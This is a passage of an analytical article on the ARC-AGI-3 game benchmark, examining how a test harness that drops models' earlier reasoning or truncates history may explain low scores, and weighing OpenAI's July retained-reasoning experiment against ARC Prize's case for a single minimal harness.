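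ARC Prize described the difference between the models as one of compression, meaning the reduction of many observations to one short theory, not the compaction of a long history. Opus 4.7 settled on a theory quickly and acted on it even when it was wrong. GPT-5.5 produced more ideas and was more likely to produce the right one, but it did not turn that idea into a plan. On AR25, where moving one piece moves another in mirror image, GPT-5.5 identified the mirror effect and then compared the game to Tetris, Frogger, Pong and the Tower of Hanoi.

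According to ARC Prize's notes, GPT-5.5 returned no reasoning traces in the default test, so ARC Prize ran it again in an "analysis mode" that encouraged it to describe what it saw and what it planned to try. The official 0.43% comes from the default test, while the account of how GPT-5.5 thinks comes from the analysis run. In the default test, the model probably wrote only its actions, as ARC Prize observed of GPT models in June. The contrast with Opus 4.7 may therefore be partly due to the different setups.

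ARC Prize's accounts of Opus 4.7 on AR25 also conflict. In May, it wrote that the model understood the mirrored movement at step 4 and then cleared the first level. In June, it wrote that the model took 136 actions to clear that level by trial and error and never stated the rule. The two accounts may describe different runs, since 160 replays average about three for each model and game. If they describe the same run, one account is wrong, and the other examples deserve some caution too.

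### Which failures could lost memory explain?

In CD82, Opus 4.7 failed to make an inference from facts still in its context window. Rolling truncation cannot explain this, because the model had made both discoveries by step 6, when the window still contained every frame and action. The loss of private reasoning is not a good explanation either, because ARC Prize observed that models other than GPT and Gemini thought aloud in their replies, and the harness kept those replies.

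Memory also played no part in GPT-5.5's first mistake on LS20, since a model can mistake a board for Breakout from the first frame. But forgetting could make such a mistake return. If the model tests the Breakout idea, sees it fail and rejects it in private reasoning, the harness deletes that rejection, and the model may make the same mistake on the next turn. The changing analogies on AR25 fit this explanation, but they come from the analysis run. If the harness carried forward the descriptions GPT-5.5 wrote in that run, the model kept changing its mind even though it could see its earlier views.

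Opus 4.7 struggled on KA59 because it held on to a false belief about clicking. Retained reasoning would have preserved that belief and the arguments for it, which might have made things worse. Truncation could also do harm. As level 2 went on, the frames from level 1 dropped out of the context window, but the belief stayed as long as the model repeated it in new replies. The model could then no longer check the belief against the moves that had suggested it.

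Truncation is more likely to explain failures in other games from the same study. On CN04, Opus 4.7 found the correct way to rotate and place a shape at step 23, but by step 60 it was pursuing an imagined progress bar in the top row. The discovery, by then 37 turns old, would still be in a 42-turn window but not in the 28-turn window that replies of 2,000 characters would leave. On AR25, the model discovered at step 227 that it could move the mirror's axis, but later began inventing rules about punching holes. By step 227, most of what it had seen on level 1 was gone from the window, and the new discovery would disappear within about forty turns unless the model kept restating it.

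Opus 4.8's long failure on DC22 looks even more like forgetting. It cleared three levels, then spent about 490 actions on the fourth, where it went through five theories that contradicted one another and made runs of identical clicks. A player who remembers that a theory has failed has little reason to go back to it. However, ARC Prize described the failure as a commitment to a wrong sub-goal after the early wins, not as a memory problem. A model could make that error even with a complete record of the game.

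Sol failed differently from the earlier models. In ARC Prize's analysis, which Alberto quotes, Sol almost always worked out the mechanics of a game and lost later, when it had to combine what it knew into a longer plan. Alberto concluded that Sol was intelligent enough to score 50% and lacked only the software to help it remember its plans. He wrote this while 7.8% was still the record, before OpenAI blamed much of Sol's confusion on the harness. The replays fit both his explanation and ARC Prize's view that Sol could not reason far enough ahead. A model can make the same moves whether it forgets its plan after each one or never had a workable plan, and every official run deleted the private reasoning that might have shown which was happening.

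## July 2026: OpenAI's test with reasoning retained

Ilan Bigio and Ted Sanders, who wrote OpenAI's July post, tested the memory explanation directly on the public games. They kept the model the same and changed what the harness retained from earlier turns.

### From the replays to the harness

Sol's low score of 7.8% on simple puzzle games puzzled OpenAI because the model had done well elsewhere. It had solved the cycle double cover conjecture, a long-standing problem about networks, and had beaten Pokémon FireRed using only images of the screen. The business professor Ethan Mollick had shown it winning a randomised daily challenge in Slay the Spire 2, a card game that came out after the model's training data ended. These successes are weak evidence about how well it learns an unfamiliar game from nothing, since players have been writing guides to Pokémon for years and Slay the Spire 2 is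 a sequel.

ARC Prize's study of GPT-5.5's replays prompted Bigio and Sanders to look at some of Sol's attempts. Their first impression matched ARC Prize's, because Sol spent a long time on each action and made little progress. They then traced much of the confusion to the harness, which deleted private reasoning and old messages. Low scores on another public benchmark, which they don't name, had also surprised them until they found that the tester's harness dropped reasoning messages.

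OpenAI first based its diagnosis on reading logs, as ARC Prize had, and doesn't say how many attempts it examined. Unlike ARC Prize, it then tested the diagnosis with an experiment.

### The rebuilt harness and its scores

Bigio and Sanders rebuilt the ARC-AGI-3 harness on OpenAI's Responses API. They sent the previous response's ID with each request, so Sol kept its earlier reasoning, and they replaced rolling truncation with compaction. They did not give Sol any information about how ARC Prize would score its play.

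At maximum reasoning effort, Sol's score on the 25 public games rose from 13.3% to 38.3%, with about one sixth of the output tokens. Its score per output token therefore rose about 17-fold. The cost probably didn't fall by the same proportion as the output tokens, because OpenAI also bills for the history that each request repeats. The post gives no costs.

OpenAI illustrated the difference with a video of CD82, the game in which the player dips a container in paint. No frontier model on ARC Prize's leaderboard for that game had got past the first level, but with the new harness Sol completed all six. *Do Coding Agents Need Executable World Models, Simplification, and Verification* (2026) had already tested an older model, GPT-5.4, as a coding agent that could write and run programs as it played, and the model finished CD82 in seven of eight configurations. The game was therefore hard for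 models mainly under the official harness, which makes it a favourable example for OpenAI.

CD82 is also only one of the 25 public games. Each contributes at most 4 points to the benchmark score, so CD82 can explain no more than 4 of the 25 points Sol gained. OpenAI did not publish the other games' scores, so it is unclear whether Sol improved a little in almost every game, or went from failing early to winning in a handful of games and did not improve in the rest.

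OpenAI estimated that the average human tester scores 48%. Sol's score rose from about a quarter of that to about four fifths. Earlier in July, Alberto had written, without giving a source, that people reliably score above 90%. Someone who finishes a game at roughly the baseline pace could plausibly score that high, but more than half of the plays in ARC Prize's table for the public games ended before the last level. According to *ARC-AGI-3*, ARC Prize also prompted testers to stop after 20 minutes and cut them off at 30. These limits probably lowered the human average only slightly, because the median unsuccessful attempt lasted 5.9 minutes.

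Sol can work out more about these games than its score of 38.3% shows. In *NVIDIA-labs OO Agents*, it scored 85.1% and completed 170 of the public games' 183 levels (the total is from *Schema*, 2026). NVIDIA's harness gave Sol a memory system and instructions for building a model of each game, and in most games the agents saved that model as working code. Code can search ahead through many possible moves, which ARC Prize had found to be Sol's weakest area of play. Because the harness provided more than memory, the result is only weak evidence about the effect of memory alone.

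### How Sol's play changed

Bigio and Sanders report that once the harness retained reasoning, Sol reasoned less about each move because it could build on its earlier understanding of the game. It also learned more as the game went on and followed more coherent strategies. When they also enabled compaction, Sol retained more of what it had learned during long runs, and it scored higher with fewer output tokens.

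OpenAI gives two reasons why compaction beats rolling truncation. Truncation deletes early observations and actions, and it also keeps the context window nearly full for much of the game, which OpenAI says can slightly impair performance. Truncation removes only enough text to get back under the limit, so every later request is close to the limit too. After compaction, the context starts short and grows again. Some of compaction's benefit could therefore come from shorter requests rather than from retaining more information.

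These are the impressions of two OpenAI employees who knew which harness they were watching. They published no counts of abandoned theories or repeated mistakes, which outsiders could use to check whether the strategies were more coherent. The drop in output tokens supports their first observation, but the total depends on both how much Sol wrote per action and how many actions it took, and OpenAI reported neither. RHAE counts only actions, so thinking less before a move cannot raise the score. The 25-point gain must come from better moves, which let Sol finish levels in fewer actions or finish more levels.

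### Tokens in place of characters

OpenAI's new harness limited the history to 175,000 tokens, whereas ARC Prize's limit, according to OpenAI, was 175,000 characters. Bigio and Sanders consider the two limits quite similar because nearly all of the text consists of grids, which take one token per character.

This is right for the official harness. With full frames and 300-character notes, a character limit fits 39 turns and a token limit fits 41. But the new harness also keeps reasoning in the context, and reasoning is mostly ordinary prose, which averages about four characters per token. The table shows how many whole turns fit under each limit if every frame takes 4,096 tokens and the visible replies are negligible.

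| Reasoning kept per turn | Turns within 175,000 tokens | Turns within 175,000 characters |
|---|---|---|
| None | 42 | 42 |
| 1,000 tokens | 34 | 21 |
| 5,000 tokens | 19 | 7 |
| 10,000 tokens | 12 | 3 |

How much this helped Sol depends on how long its reasoning was, which OpenAI did not report. If Sol wrote a few hundred tokens per move, it hardly mattered whether the limit was in tokens or characters. If it wrote several thousand, a character limit would have forced compaction more than twice as often. *When the harness decides success*, which tested a Gemini model with a similar pair of limits, treats the token limit as a later trigger and counts it as part of the change from truncation to compaction. This also makes sense for OpenAI's experiment, which introduced the new limit and compaction together.

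### Retention's share of the gain

Two settings with two values each make four possible conditions. OpenAI published scores for two of them.

| Earlier reasoning | When the history gets too long | Sol's score on the public games |
|---|---|---|
| Dropped | Truncation | 13.3% |
| Retained | Truncation | Not published |
| Dropped | Compaction | Not published |
| Retained | Compaction | 38.3% |

OpenAI's chart does not separate the effects of the two settings. According to its caption in The Decoder's *OpenAI claims GPT-5.6 Sol beats Opus 5 on ARC-AGI-3*, the chart compares the official harness with the one that has both settings on. *When the harness decides success* also notes that OpenAI reported only the combined effect. How much of the gain came from retained reasoning is unknown.

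Bigio and Sanders do seem to have run the second condition, since they describe how Sol played with its reasoning retained before they turned to compaction. They call compaction "the next improvement" and report that it raised the score. If they were comparing it with retention alone, then retention alone scored less than 38.3% and presumably more than 13.3%. Write *K* for that missing score. The gain then splits into two parts:

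38.3 − 13.3 = (*K* − 13.3) + (38.3 − *K*)

The first part is due to retention and the second to compaction. If *K* were 18%, retention would account for 4.7 of the 25 points, or about a fifth. If *K* were 33%, it would account for 19.7 points, or nearly four fifths. OpenAI has published nothing that favours either value.

Even knowing *K* would not determine how much of the gain came from each setting, because the split depends on which setting is added first. Let *C* be the score with compaction alone. Retention adds *K* − 13.3 points if the harness truncates and 38.3 − *C* points if it compacts. These two values are equal only if the effects of the settings are additive.

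The effects of retention and compaction may not simply add up. Retained reasoning takes up space, so under truncation it pushes out old frames sooner. At 5,000 tokens of reasoning per turn, Sol would see the last 19 turns instead of the last 42. Compaction would then repair a loss that retention had made worse. Without retention, the compaction summary could draw only on frames, moves and Sol's brief notes. Each setting might therefore help fairly little by itself and a lot in combination, in which case the gain couldn't be divided into a separate share for each. Or one of them might account for nearly all of the gain. To find out, OpenAI would have to publish scores for all four combinations of the two settings.

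ARC Prize's own test of GPT-6 Astra in September does not help here, because ARC Prize also changed both settings together.

### Could chance or other differences explain the gain?

OpenAI doesn't give the number of runs or a margin of error for either score. ARC Prize's official scores come from single runs too, but scores on individual games can vary a great deal between runs. *When the harness decides success* includes two runs of Gemini 3.8 Flash on the public game FT09, under the same version of the Standard harness, that scored 58.17% and 18.11%.

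That pair of runs provides a rough check on OpenAI's result. Two runs 40 points apart suggest a standard deviation of about 28 points for a single game. If scores on all 25 games varied that much, the average over the set would have a standard deviation of 28/√25, or 5.6 points, and the difference between two such averages would have a standard deviation of about 8 points. Sol's gain of 25 points is about three times as large, so chance is unlikely to explain it even if OpenAI ran each condition once. The true effect could still be some 15 points larger or smaller. This estimate of the variation rests on one pair of runs by a different model. It is probably too high, because Sol must have scored close to zero on many games under the official harness, and scores that low leave little room for variation.

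The origin of the baseline matters more. *NVIDIA-labs OO Agents* attributes the 13.3% to ARC Prize's own evaluation of Sol. If OpenAI took its baseline from there, the experiment compares a test by ARC Prize with a test by OpenAI, and the two may have differed in other ways. ARC Prize limits the number of actions per level, and OpenAI doesn't mention whether its harness did the same. Without the limit, a slow model could go on to earn points on later levels. OpenAI also doesn't say whether its prompt kept the invitation to take notes that ARC Prize added in June. Having the same team run both harnesses in the same week would have removed these doubts.

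Bigio and Sanders also scored their harness on the games whose replays had given them the idea. This is usually a reason for suspicion, since developers can tune a harness to the games they test it on. ARC Prize saw the results of such tuning when it hired researchers to build harnesses around three public games and then tried them on the rest of the set. According to *ARC-AGI-3*, the harnesses did extremely well on some of those games and failed completely on others. Bigio and Sanders had little to tune, because both settings were already in use in ChatGPT and Codex and neither contains anything about grids or puzzles.

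The gain might not be as large on other games. ARC Prize chose the public set as a demonstration, and the withheld games cover a wider range of mechanics with little overlap. Longer levels would presumably make memory more valuable, but a better memory might make no difference in games where Sol never finds the goal.

### Why 38.3% is not comparable with 7.8% or 30.2%

OpenAI could not use the semi-private games for its test, because only ARC Prize runs tests on that set. The leaderboard scores, including Sol's 7.8% and Opus 5's 30.2%, come from the semi-private set.

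Press coverage mixed the two sets. The Decoder reported that Sol's 38.3% beat Opus 5's 30.2%, and gave Sol's score in the official harness as 7.8%. Part of the nearly fivefold difference between Sol's two scores comes from switching to different games. The comparison with Opus 5 is worse, because the games, harness, tester and reasoning effort (high for Opus 5, maximum for Sol) all differed.

The difference between the sets is hard to correct for, because ARC Prize first called the public games the easier set and later the harder one. Under its current testing policy, ARC Prize expects systems to score higher on the semi-private games and counts a gap of up to 15 points between the sets as good agreement. Sol's official scores are 5.5 points apart, well within that range, but Sol scored higher on the public games. So did Opus 4.8, with 4.9% on the public games and 1.5% on the semi-private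 ones.

These gaps are small when counted in games. One public game is worth 4 points, so Sol's lead on the public set is less than one and a half games, and a single lucky win could account for most of it. Prior exposure is another possible explanation, since anyone can download the public games.

The two descriptions could also both be true, for models of different strength. A set with easy opening levels and a few very hard final levels would look easier when tested with weak models, which earn most of their points on the opening levels, and harder when tested with strong models, which lose most of their points on the hardest final levels. The public set contains at least one game, BP35, that only 2 of 14 human testers finished. ARC Prize wrote its first description when the best models scored below 1%. By the time of the current policy, GPT-6 Astra was close to 100%. ARC Prize has not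 explained the change, so this is a guess.

It is unclear whether the public or semi-private set is harder for a model at Sol's level, so Sol's ranking against Opus 5 depends on how one converts its public score to a semi-private one. Under the official harness, Sol's semi-private score was 58% of its public score. Taking 58% of 38.3% gives 22.2%, below Opus 5's score. Subtracting the 5.5-point gap between Sol's two official scores instead gives 32.8%, above Opus 5's score. If the semi-private games are easier, as they are according to the policy, the result would be higher than 38.3%. Only ARC Prize could measure the score directly, by running Sol on the semi-private games with both settings on. In November 2026, ARC Prize's results page still listed GPT-5.6 at 7.78%.

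## Why earlier reasoning can help in a game with hidden rules

Retaining a model's reasoning gives it no new information about a game, because the reasoning only draws conclusions from evidence already in the frames and the moves that produced them. A model with a complete record of those frames and moves could therefore work out the rules again on every turn and choose the same moves as a model that remembered its reasoning. Even under the official harness, Sol had a complete record early in each game, before truncation began. If losing its reasoning hurt Sol's play during that period, missing evidence cannot be the cause.

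### A complete record is enough in theory

In a partially observable decision problem, an agent cannot see the full state of its surroundings. *Memento 3* (2026) describes an ARC-AGI-3 level as this kind of problem because the frame may not show all of the hidden state. On the last level of LS20, for example, fog covers everything outside the area around the player.

The player also starts without knowing the rules, so it has to consider many theories, each a full account of the rules and the hidden state. A belief state is the list of these theories with a probability for each. Write *b*ₜ(*m*) for the probability of theory *m* after *t* turns. The games involve no chance, so each new frame either fits a theory or refutes it:

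*b*ₜ(*m*) = *b*ₜ₋₁(*m*) / *Z* if *m* predicted the frame, and 0 if it did not

Here *Z* is the total probability of the theories that predicted the frame. Suppose three theories have probabilities of 50%, 30% and 20%, and the next frame rules out the first. The other two rise to 60% and 40%, and their ratio stays the same.

A belief state contains everything in the history that matters for choosing the next action. Lidayan, Bjorner and colleagues (2025), in *ABBEL*, trace this result to a 1965 paper by Karl Johan Åström. A player could thus discard the record and keep only the belief state, or keep only the record and recalculate the belief state when needed. Reasoning written along the way adds no evidence:

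P(theory | record, reasoning) = P(theory | record)

But the theory ignores the computation that the recalculation takes. A language model keeps no list of theories with probabilities. *Seeing Isn't Believing* (2026) explains that many agents leave the model to infer its beliefs from the history each time it chooses an action. Those beliefs may differ from an ideal player's. An ideal player acts the same way after any two histories that lead to the same belief state, but *Belief-State Engine* (2026) points out that a model responding to the text of a history is not guaranteed to do so.

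A sudoku has the same gap between having the evidence and working out what it implies. The printed clues determine every cell, but a solver who erased everything except those clues after each entry would have to keep starting over, and would make mistakes, especially on harder puzzles.

An experiment in *Computation, Not Memory* comes close to testing this directly, because the full record stayed in the prompt. The model had to archive unlocked files without touching locked ones. The system occasionally announced that it had switched a file's lock, but not whether the file was now locked, so the model had to work that out from the history. In eight-turn episodes, Qwen3-8B broke the rule in 22.8% of its attempts when it acted without reasoning. Fresh reasoning on each turn cut this to 1.9%, and keeping the old reasoning as well cut it only to 1.4%. Keeping old reasoning did help in sixteen-turn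 episodes, where the rate with fresh reasoning alone was 4.6%.

The model did well at working things out again in a short task, but less well in one twice as long. ARC-AGI-3 should be harder still, because a game has thousands of cells and rules the player has to discover. In the file task, the model was given the rules and had only four files to track.

### What disappears with the reasoning

If its reasoning is discarded between turns, a model that has compared two frames and concluded that a tile rotates the key must compare them again on the next turn. The rule "the white plus rotates the key" takes about ten tokens to state, while the two frames that show it take more than 8,000. Once truncation deletes those frames, the model can keep the rule only by repeating it in later text.

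Rejected theories are lost too. The record contains the move that refuted a theory but not the theory itself, so the model may generate the theory again and retest it. Li and colleagues deleted reasoning from the first 40% of a session's turns. In an extreme case of repetition, the model R1-Distill-14B then requested the same list of files 418 times on one task, although its earlier requests and their results were still in the context.

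A model may misread its own experiments if it no longer has the reasoning behind them. Suppose it steps on a plain tile to check that nothing happens, and the frame doesn't change. This rules out a theory, but without its earlier reasoning, the model may see only a wasted move and miss what the result showed.

An agent can also lose a plan that takes several moves, because the record contains only the moves already made. Wang and colleagues measured how much performance depends on the most recent reasoning by continuing agents from fixed points in a task. The agents scored 0.872 on a rule-based check with either all their earlier reasoning or only the latest. They scored 0.760 with all but the latest and 0.675 with none. The latest reasoning probably matters so much because it contains the current plan and repeats whatever is still relevant to it.

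Finally, a player has to carry rules from one level to the next, as with the white plus in LS20. The board changes completely when a new level starts, so the evidence for those rules is in frames that don't resemble the current one. A model with only the record has to recognise that those frames still matter.

### An invented game

The following made-up game shows these losses together. The board has a lamp, a white tile, a grey tile and a gate. On each turn the player steps on a tile or tries to enter the gate. The lamp starts red, and each step on the white tile changes it from red to yellow, yellow to green, or green back to red. The gate opens only when the lamp is green, but the player doesn't know any of these rules.

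To keep the example small, suppose the player considers only six theories. The lamp changes either when the player steps on the white tile or after every move, and the gate opens on red, yellow or green. The table shows two runs of the same model, and the harness keeps every frame and move in both.

| Turn | Reasoning retained | Theories left in this run | Reasoning dropped |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | White tile: lamp turns yellow | 6 | White tile: lamp turns yellow |
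| 2 | Grey tile: lamp stays yellow | 3 | Grey tile: lamp stays yellow |
| 3 | Gate: stays shut | 2 | Gate: stays shut |
| 4 | White tile: lamp turns green | 2 | White tile: lamp turns green |
| 5 | Gate: opens, level 1 complete | 1 | White tile: lamp turns red |
| 6 | Level 2, white tile: lamp turns yellow | 1 | Level 1, white tile: lamp turns yellow |

On turn 2, the model steps on the grey tile to find out whether the lamp changes by itself. It does not, which rules out three theories. On turn 3, the gate stays shut, so yellow is the wrong colour. The model then plans to change the lamp once more and try the gate again.

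The runs diverge on turn 5. With its reasoning retained, the model reads its plan and tries the gate. Without it, the model sees that the lamp is green and that the gate did not open two turns earlier. It treats the gate as a wall, returns to the only object that has had an effect, and turns the lamp red. It then has to cycle through the colours to get back to green, so the earliest it can finish using the green lamp is turn 8. If the human baseline is five actions, finishing on turn 8 lowers the level score from 100% to (5/8)², or 39%.

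A model could still avoid this mistake after losing its earlier reasoning. If it studied every frame in the record carefully, it would work out on turn 5 that it should try the gate on green. A visible note on turn 4, such as "try the gate on green next", would also have preserved the plan. Losing the reasoning makes the mistake more likely, and a long game offers many chances to make it.

The first run also has an advantage on level 2. If the lamp starts red again, the model can use the rule from its earlier reasoning, which is to take two steps on the white tile and make one move into the gate. The model in the second run has to recover the same rule from the level 1 frames.

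### The cost of interpreting the game again

OpenAI gave this kind of repeated work as the reason Sol thought for so long before each move. A simple model shows how the cost could grow. Suppose it takes *c* tokens of reasoning to interpret one turn of the record and *d* tokens to choose a move. A model with its earlier interpretation has to interpret only the newest turn, so over *n* turns it writes

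*n*(*c* + *d*)

tokens. A model that starts again each time has to interpret one turn, then two, then three, and writes

*c* · *n*(*n* + 1) / 2 + *d* · *n*

The table uses 50 tokens for *c* and 300 for *d*. It also assumes that the harness keeps only the last 40 turns of the record, so the number of tokens needed to interpret the record stops growing after turn 40.

| Turns | Tokens when starting again | Tokens when updating | Ratio |
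|---|---|---|---|
| 6 | 2,850 | 2,100 | 1.4 |
| 20 | 16,500 | 7,000 | 2.4 |
| 40 | 53,000 | 14,000 | 3.8 |
| 200 | 421,000 | 70,000 | 6.0 |

The last ratio matches the sixfold reduction OpenAI reported only because of the values chosen. If interpreting a turn took 10 tokens instead of 50, the ratio could never exceed 2.3. OpenAI's figure also covers whole runs, in which Sol may have taken a different number of actions. The pattern is more useful than the exact numbers. Under these assumptions, retention saves little in short games and much more in long ones.

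Lidayan and colleagues tested a related way to save tokens in five tasks, including Wordle and Twenty Questions. They had models write down their beliefs after each move and then choose the next move from those beliefs alone. DeepSeek R1 used 62% fewer reasoning tokens to choose a move than it did with the full history, and Gemini 2.5 Pro used 19% fewer. Including the tokens used to write the beliefs, R1 used 24% fewer tokens per step and Gemini used 48% more.

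They also found that models with access to both their earlier beliefs and the full history often worked out their beliefs from scratch anyway. Retained reasoning can save a model work only if the model relies on it, and Sol's drop in output suggests that Sol did.

Part of that drop may have come from compaction. In *Why Pay for Long Reasoning When Rewrite Do Trick?*, Hristov (2026) tested whether models imitate the length of their own past reasoning. Hristov had GPT-5.6 Sol rewrite other models' earlier reasoning as short statements, then had each model continue from either the original or the shorter version. Models reasoned less after the shorter version in 151 of 172 comparisons, with median reductions between 20% and 50% depending on the model. The number of correct answers hardly changed, from 165 to 166 out of 174. Paraphrases of about the original length did not shorten later reasoning.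 If the same is true of Sol, compaction could reduce its output even when compaction preserves no more knowledge about the game.

Lost reasoning lowers the score only when a poor interpretation leads to a wasted move. Suppose a model would match the human baseline, except that a share *q* of its actions is wasted. Its level score is then

S = (1 − *q*)²

so wasting a tenth of its actions costs the model 19% of the score. Run in the other direction, the square shows how much Sol's play had to improve. If it had finished the same levels under both harnesses, it would have needed about 41% fewer actions on each to go from 13.3% to 38.3%. It probably finished more levels as well, so the actual reduction on levels it had already been able to finish could be smaller.

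The human baseline allows for some exploration. *ARC-AGI-3* measures this allowance by comparing the best first attempts with the shortest solution for someone who knows the rules. A player who forgets a discovery and makes it again repeats exploration that the baseline allows for only once.

Repeating work can also use up actions. In one of Li and colleagues' tasks, Qwen3-8B finished in 6 tool calls when it had its earlier reasoning. Without it, the model reached the same plan and succeeded, but took 410 calls. In another task, removing the reasoning added only one call. These runs would all count equally toward an ordinary success rate, but in ARC-AGI-3 a player who took 410 actions against a baseline of 6 would score 0.02%, and ARC Prize would have stopped the run after 30 actions.

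### An unfamiliar kind of history

Another possible explanation is that OpenAI trained Sol with its earlier reasoning kept in the history, so Sol might play worse when that reasoning is missing, even if it contained nothing useful.

In *The Illusion of Diminishing Returns*, Sinha, Arun and colleagues (2025) asked ordinary language models to reason step by step over many turns, then removed the reasoning from earlier turns. The models stopped reasoning altogether, apparently because they copied the pattern of earlier turns without reasoning. Qwen3's reasoning models, whose training had included histories without old reasoning, kept reasoning. Sol also kept reasoning under the official harness, but an unfamiliar history could affect it in less visible ways.

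The two explanations lead to different predictions.

| Test | If the lost work matters | If the training matters |
|---|---|---|
| Short and long games | The loss grows with the length of the game | The loss can be large from the second turn |
| Good visible notes | They recover most of the loss | They recover little of it |
| A model trained without old reasoning | It also plays better with its reasoning kept | It gains little |
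| Deleting only part of the reasoning | It does less harm than deleting everything | It can do more harm, if the mixture is less familiar |

*Computation, Not Memory* found that retention helped more in longer episodes, where the model would otherwise have had more to work out again. This supports the explanation that retention helps by sparing the model from redoing lost work. ARC Prize's later tests of GPT-6 Astra, which took excellent notes, are relevant to the second prediction.

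Comparisons between models favour the training explanation. Qwen3's standard format removes earlier reasoning, and Li and colleagues found that deleting it changed the success rates of three Qwen3 models on BFCL by at most 3.1 percentage points. When they varied the share deleted from 0% to 100% for Qwen3-32B, its success rate stayed between 53.0% and 56.5%. MiniMax designed M2 to carry its full reasoning forward, and the model did much worse on Tau² without it. *The MiniMax-M2 Series* (2026) attributes this loss to repeated work, because the model must rebuild its conclusions every turn and gradually drifts off course. M2's result fits both explanations. The Qwen3 results fit the training explanation better, although BFCL's tasks are short and may give those models little to remember.

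Li and colleagues' results from partial deletion support different explanations for different models. GLM-Z1-32B succeeded in 29.1% of sessions with all its reasoning, 27.8% with none from earlier turns, and only 23.8% without the reasoning from the first 40% of turns. R1-Distill-14B repeated a call in 22.7% of sessions after full deletion and in 66.4% after partial deletion. Lost information cannot explain why removing less reasoning did more harm for these two models, but an unfamiliar mixture of turns with and without reasoning could. Baichuan-M2-32B's results fit the lost-work explanation, since its success rate fell from 51.8% to 14.7% with partial deletion and to 0.5% with full deletion.

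Both explanations could be true of Sol. To separate them, OpenAI would have to train two versions of the same model, one with old reasoning in its history and one without, and have both play under both harnesses. It has published no such test. If training is the main cause, a developer could make a model play well under the official harness by training it on histories like the ones that harness produces. If the work itself is the main cause, such training would help only as far as it taught the model to take better notes or reread the record more efficiently.

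### How retained reasoning can do harm

Old reasoning takes up space, and models can perform worse as their context grows. Sinha and colleagues measured this with a very easy task. They gave models a list of words with a number for each, then named one word per turn and asked for a running total. Most of the models were almost perfect on the first turn, but by turn 15 even the best of them, Qwen3-32B without its thinking mode, had made an error in more than half of its runs. Length alone caused some of this decline, because accuracy was lower at turn 100 than at the start even when the researchers replaced the history with a fully correct one. Length hardly affected models with more than 200 billion parameters over 100 turns, which agrees with OpenAI's description of the effect as slight.

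Longer histories also contain more irrelevant material, which *PABU* (2026) argues often leads agents to take redundant actions. On 80 office, coding, security and web tasks, Wang and colleagues found that deleting all earlier reasoning raised the average score from 62.7 to 71.8 and cut token use by 63%. Most of the gain came from the security tasks, while the coding score barely changed. A model playing ARC-AGI-3 could lose more from this deletion because it has no files to consult.

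Mistakes in the history can cause further mistakes. When Sinha and colleagues inserted more wrong totals into the earlier turns, the models were wrong more often at turn 100. Larger models were no more resistant. *Geometry of Divergence* (2026) summarises a related study in which Laban and colleagues gave models the requirements of a task a little at a time. Average performance fell by 39% across six kinds of task, partly because the models relied too much on their earlier, mistaken answers.

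The inserted errors did not affect Qwen3's reasoning models. Sinha and colleagues offer two possible reasons. Reinforcement learning may have taught the models to aim for a correct result instead of continuing the pattern, or removing their old reasoning may have let them approach each turn afresh. If the second reason is right, retaining reasoning could make the models susceptible to earlier errors. We cannot tell from their experiment which reason is right, because the Qwen3 models never had their old reasoning in context.

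In a game with hidden rules, the most damaging mistake to preserve would be a false theory. ARC Prize had already seen one become entrenched in KA59, where Opus 4.7 won a level with the wrong idea of what a click did. *Failing to Falsify* (Jhaveri, GX-Chen and colleagues, 2026) studied the habit behind such failures using a classic psychological test. The player sees three numbers that follow a hidden rule, such as 2, 4, 6, and proposes other triples to work out the rule. Someone who suspects "even numbers rising by two" and tries 8, 10, 12 gets a yes, but would get the same answer if the rule were "any rising numbers". Trying 1, 2, 3 would tell the two apart.

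The study tested eleven models, counting Qwen3's thinking and non-thinking modes separately, in 80 games of up to 45 turns. The models mostly proposed tests that agreed with their current guess. In its thinking mode, Qwen3-8B proposed a triple that contradicted its guess in about one of every eight tests, and it found the rule in 21% of games. Gemini 2.5 Pro did so in about 40% of its tests and found the rule in 73% of games. Prompts that encouraged the models to look for counterexamples raised the average success rate from 42% to 56%. Retaining earlier reasoning could reinforce the habit of choosing tests that agree with the current guess, but the study did not show that it does, because it did not compare games with and without that reasoning.

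However, models do not always keep their first ideas. *LLM sequential decision making under uncertainty in biochemical domains* (2026) followed models through a series of experiments and estimated their beliefs from both their reasoning and the experiments they chose. The first results seem to have overwritten most of the models' initial beliefs, and the models did not show a pattern of updating too little as results came in. ARC-AGI-3 also gives a player frequent chances to notice an error, since every frame can contradict a false theory.

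Compaction may weaken that protection. *Agent-BRACE* (2026) warns that a free-form summary tends to reduce several possibilities to a single best guess. After turn 3 of the invented game, the gate might open on red or on green. A summary that recorded only "the gate needs green" would be right in that game. But if the answer were red, the summary would omit the correct theory and leave no sign that the question had been open.

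When Lidayan and colleagues replaced the full record with a summary, success rates fell by up to 58% for DeepSeek R1 and 17% for Gemini 2.5 Pro, depending on the task. Some summaries left out facts, some contained faulty inferences, such as that a secret code could not repeat a character, and some described moves that had never happened. The models usually corrected themselves when a new observation contradicted the summary, but by then they had sometimes wasted too many turns to recover. With the full history, they could find the error sooner. Retained reasoning is therefore safest while the frames it refers to are still in the context, but in a long game compaction eventually replaces them.

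## July to September 2026: ARC Prize's reply and the rules for fair testing

A benchmark's designers have to decide whether to allow retained reasoning, even if it helps a model play. ARC Prize had left it out of its deliberately simple harness. OpenAI's July result made that choice the subject of a public argument about what an ARC-AGI-3 score should measure.

### The case for one minimal harness

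ARC Prize wants its official leaderboard to show how close models are to general intelligence, which it defines in *ARC-AGI-3* as the ability to handle problems a system was not specifically designed or trained for. It therefore tries to discount two kinds of preparation that make the score partly a measure of the developer's intelligence. First, a developer who knows the public games can build a system around them. ARC Prize released an extreme example, a program that scores 100% on all 25 public games by replaying human moves. Second, a developer can prepare for this type of game in general, by training a model on many imitations or by writing strategies for such games into the harness.

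ARC Prize gives the model no briefing or external tools because a person walking into its testing centre for the first time gets none. In The Decoder's *ARC-AGI-3 offers $2M to any AI that matches untrained humans*, François Chollet argues that since ordinary people can solve the games unaided, a true AGI (artificial general intelligence) should not need special instructions. He says that anyone who expects AI always to need human help with a new task sees AI only as a tool for automation.

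A shared harness also makes scores easier to compare. If each company used its own harness, a higher score might come from better software around the model. *ARC-AGI-3 2026* (2026), a blog post by the software vendor Noqta, describes the worry that a leaderboard would measure engineering budgets.

### The Duke test

ARC Prize also had experimental evidence from the researchers it had hired to build harnesses around three public games, LS20, FT09 and VC33. The researchers had no access to the other public games at the time. With Duke University's harness, a model solved all three games in about as many actions as people need. On the full public set, the same harness raised Claude Opus 4.6's score to 97.1% on the TR87 variant but left it at 0% on BP35.

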